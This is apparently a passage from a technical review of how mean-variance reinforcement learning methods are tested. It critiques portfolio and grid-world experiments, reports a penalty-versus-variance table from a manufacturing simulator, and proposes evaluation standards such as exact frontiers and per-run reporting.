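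The targets are another problem. The agent's return is the total over 12 months, and equal weights earn almost 10% in that time. If ζ refers to this total, the targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5 are far below what equal weights earn, and the guarantee of efficiency does not apply. If ζ refers to a single month, the mean return still exceeds the target in all three datasets for ζ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.75, so these policies fail the paper's own check. The variance limits of 2.5, 5 and 10 have a similar problem. Every portfolio tested had a monthly variance of at least 9.65, so a fully invested portfolio will usually have a 12-month variance far above all three limits. On 25 groups, the tightest limit produced a variance of 48.9, compared with 34.0 for the other two.

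The reported variance measures the spread of 240 monthly returns, not of the 12-month totals that the agents learned to control. If monthly returns were uncorrelated and had a constant mean, the variance of the totals would be 12 times as large and the ranking would be the same, but real returns may not meet either condition.

The network has 5,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, but it was trained for only ten episodes, or 120 monthly rewards. Differences between the portfolios may therefore come from the random starting weights as much as from the training objective, and one set of results per setting is not enough to separate the two effects.

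### Recent experiments

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* measured return variance directly and repeated each experiment in ten training runs with different random seeds. The main test is a 12 × 12 grid with a goal worth 50 and a frozen area in the middle, where rewards are random but equal on average to those elsewhere. With a penalty of 0.1, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, while the mean stayed between 35 and 40. In a continuous version of the task, the variance fell by 40 to 50%.

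*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* justifies this task on the grounds that its designers know where the noise is, whereas simulated robots mix uncertainty about the model with randomness in the environment. But the agent loses only a little time by walking around the frozen area, so the test shows that it can reduce variance when the sacrifice is small, and provides little evidence about harder trade-offs.

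The paper's simulator of superconductor manufacturing does contain a trade-off, because running the heater near its limits produces more noise. Its results come from 400 test episodes per setting, 40 for each of the ten seeds.

| Penalty | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 |

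If the agents found the best policy for a penalty on the true return variance, a larger penalty could never increase the variance. Here, however, the policy with a penalty of 1 has a larger standard deviation than the policy with 0.01, and it dominates the one with 0.001. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* attributes this to a penalty so strong that the agent settles on nearly the same action at every step. Since this penalty does not estimate the return variance, there is no theoretical guarantee of how the policies will be ordered.

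In larger tasks, researchers often measure something other than the variance of the return. Luo and colleagues plotted the mean return and how often the agent avoided the risky region. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) includes a mean-variance objective among its baselines in two simulated navigation tasks, in which the agent learns from stored data. Its own method had the highest success rate over five seeds, but success rates do not show whether the mean-variance agent reduced the variance of its return or how much reward it gave up.

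### What a convincing test would include

On a small task, researchers can calculate the exact frontier and measure how far each trained policy lies from it. The selling task has only a few states, and Xia and Yu's inventory problem has known solutions for each starting stock. Xia and Yu remark that research on mean and variance in control theory, Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning has hardly merged. In the portfolio task, comparison with an exact frontier would have revealed the policies that score −160 where 0.05 is achievable.

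The test should compare the trained policy with two frontiers, one for policies that see their running reward and one for policies that do not. The agents in the portfolio experiments do not see their past gains, so a trained policy could fall short of the first frontier because it lacks this information. If it fell short of the second, that would suggest a problem with the training.

Each method also needs the same number of parameter settings and training episodes, and the settings should cover the same part of the frontier. The relation between ζ and λ gives a starting point for matching targets and penalties, and variance limits should lie below the variance of the policy with the highest mean. Tuning should include the step sizes, because sensitivity to them is a main objection to the two-timescale method. Luo and colleagues did part of this by varying the learning rate and λ for each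 measure of spread over ten seeds.

Test results should be reported separately for each training run, because pooling episodes from several runs adds the variance between the policies' mean returns. If ten runs each produce a policy with a return variance of 4, and the means of these policies have a variance of 2, the pooled variance is 6, the same as if one of the ten policies were picked at random for each episode. A user who deploys one of these policies gets a variance of 4.

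The precision of a variance estimate also depends on the number of test episodes. For normal returns, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 14% of its value with 100 episodes, 7% with 400 and 0.4% with 100,000. Heavy-tailed returns need more episodes for the same precision. Kato and colleagues used 100,000 episodes, which is ample for measuring a single policy, so adding training runs would be more useful on that task than adding test episodes.
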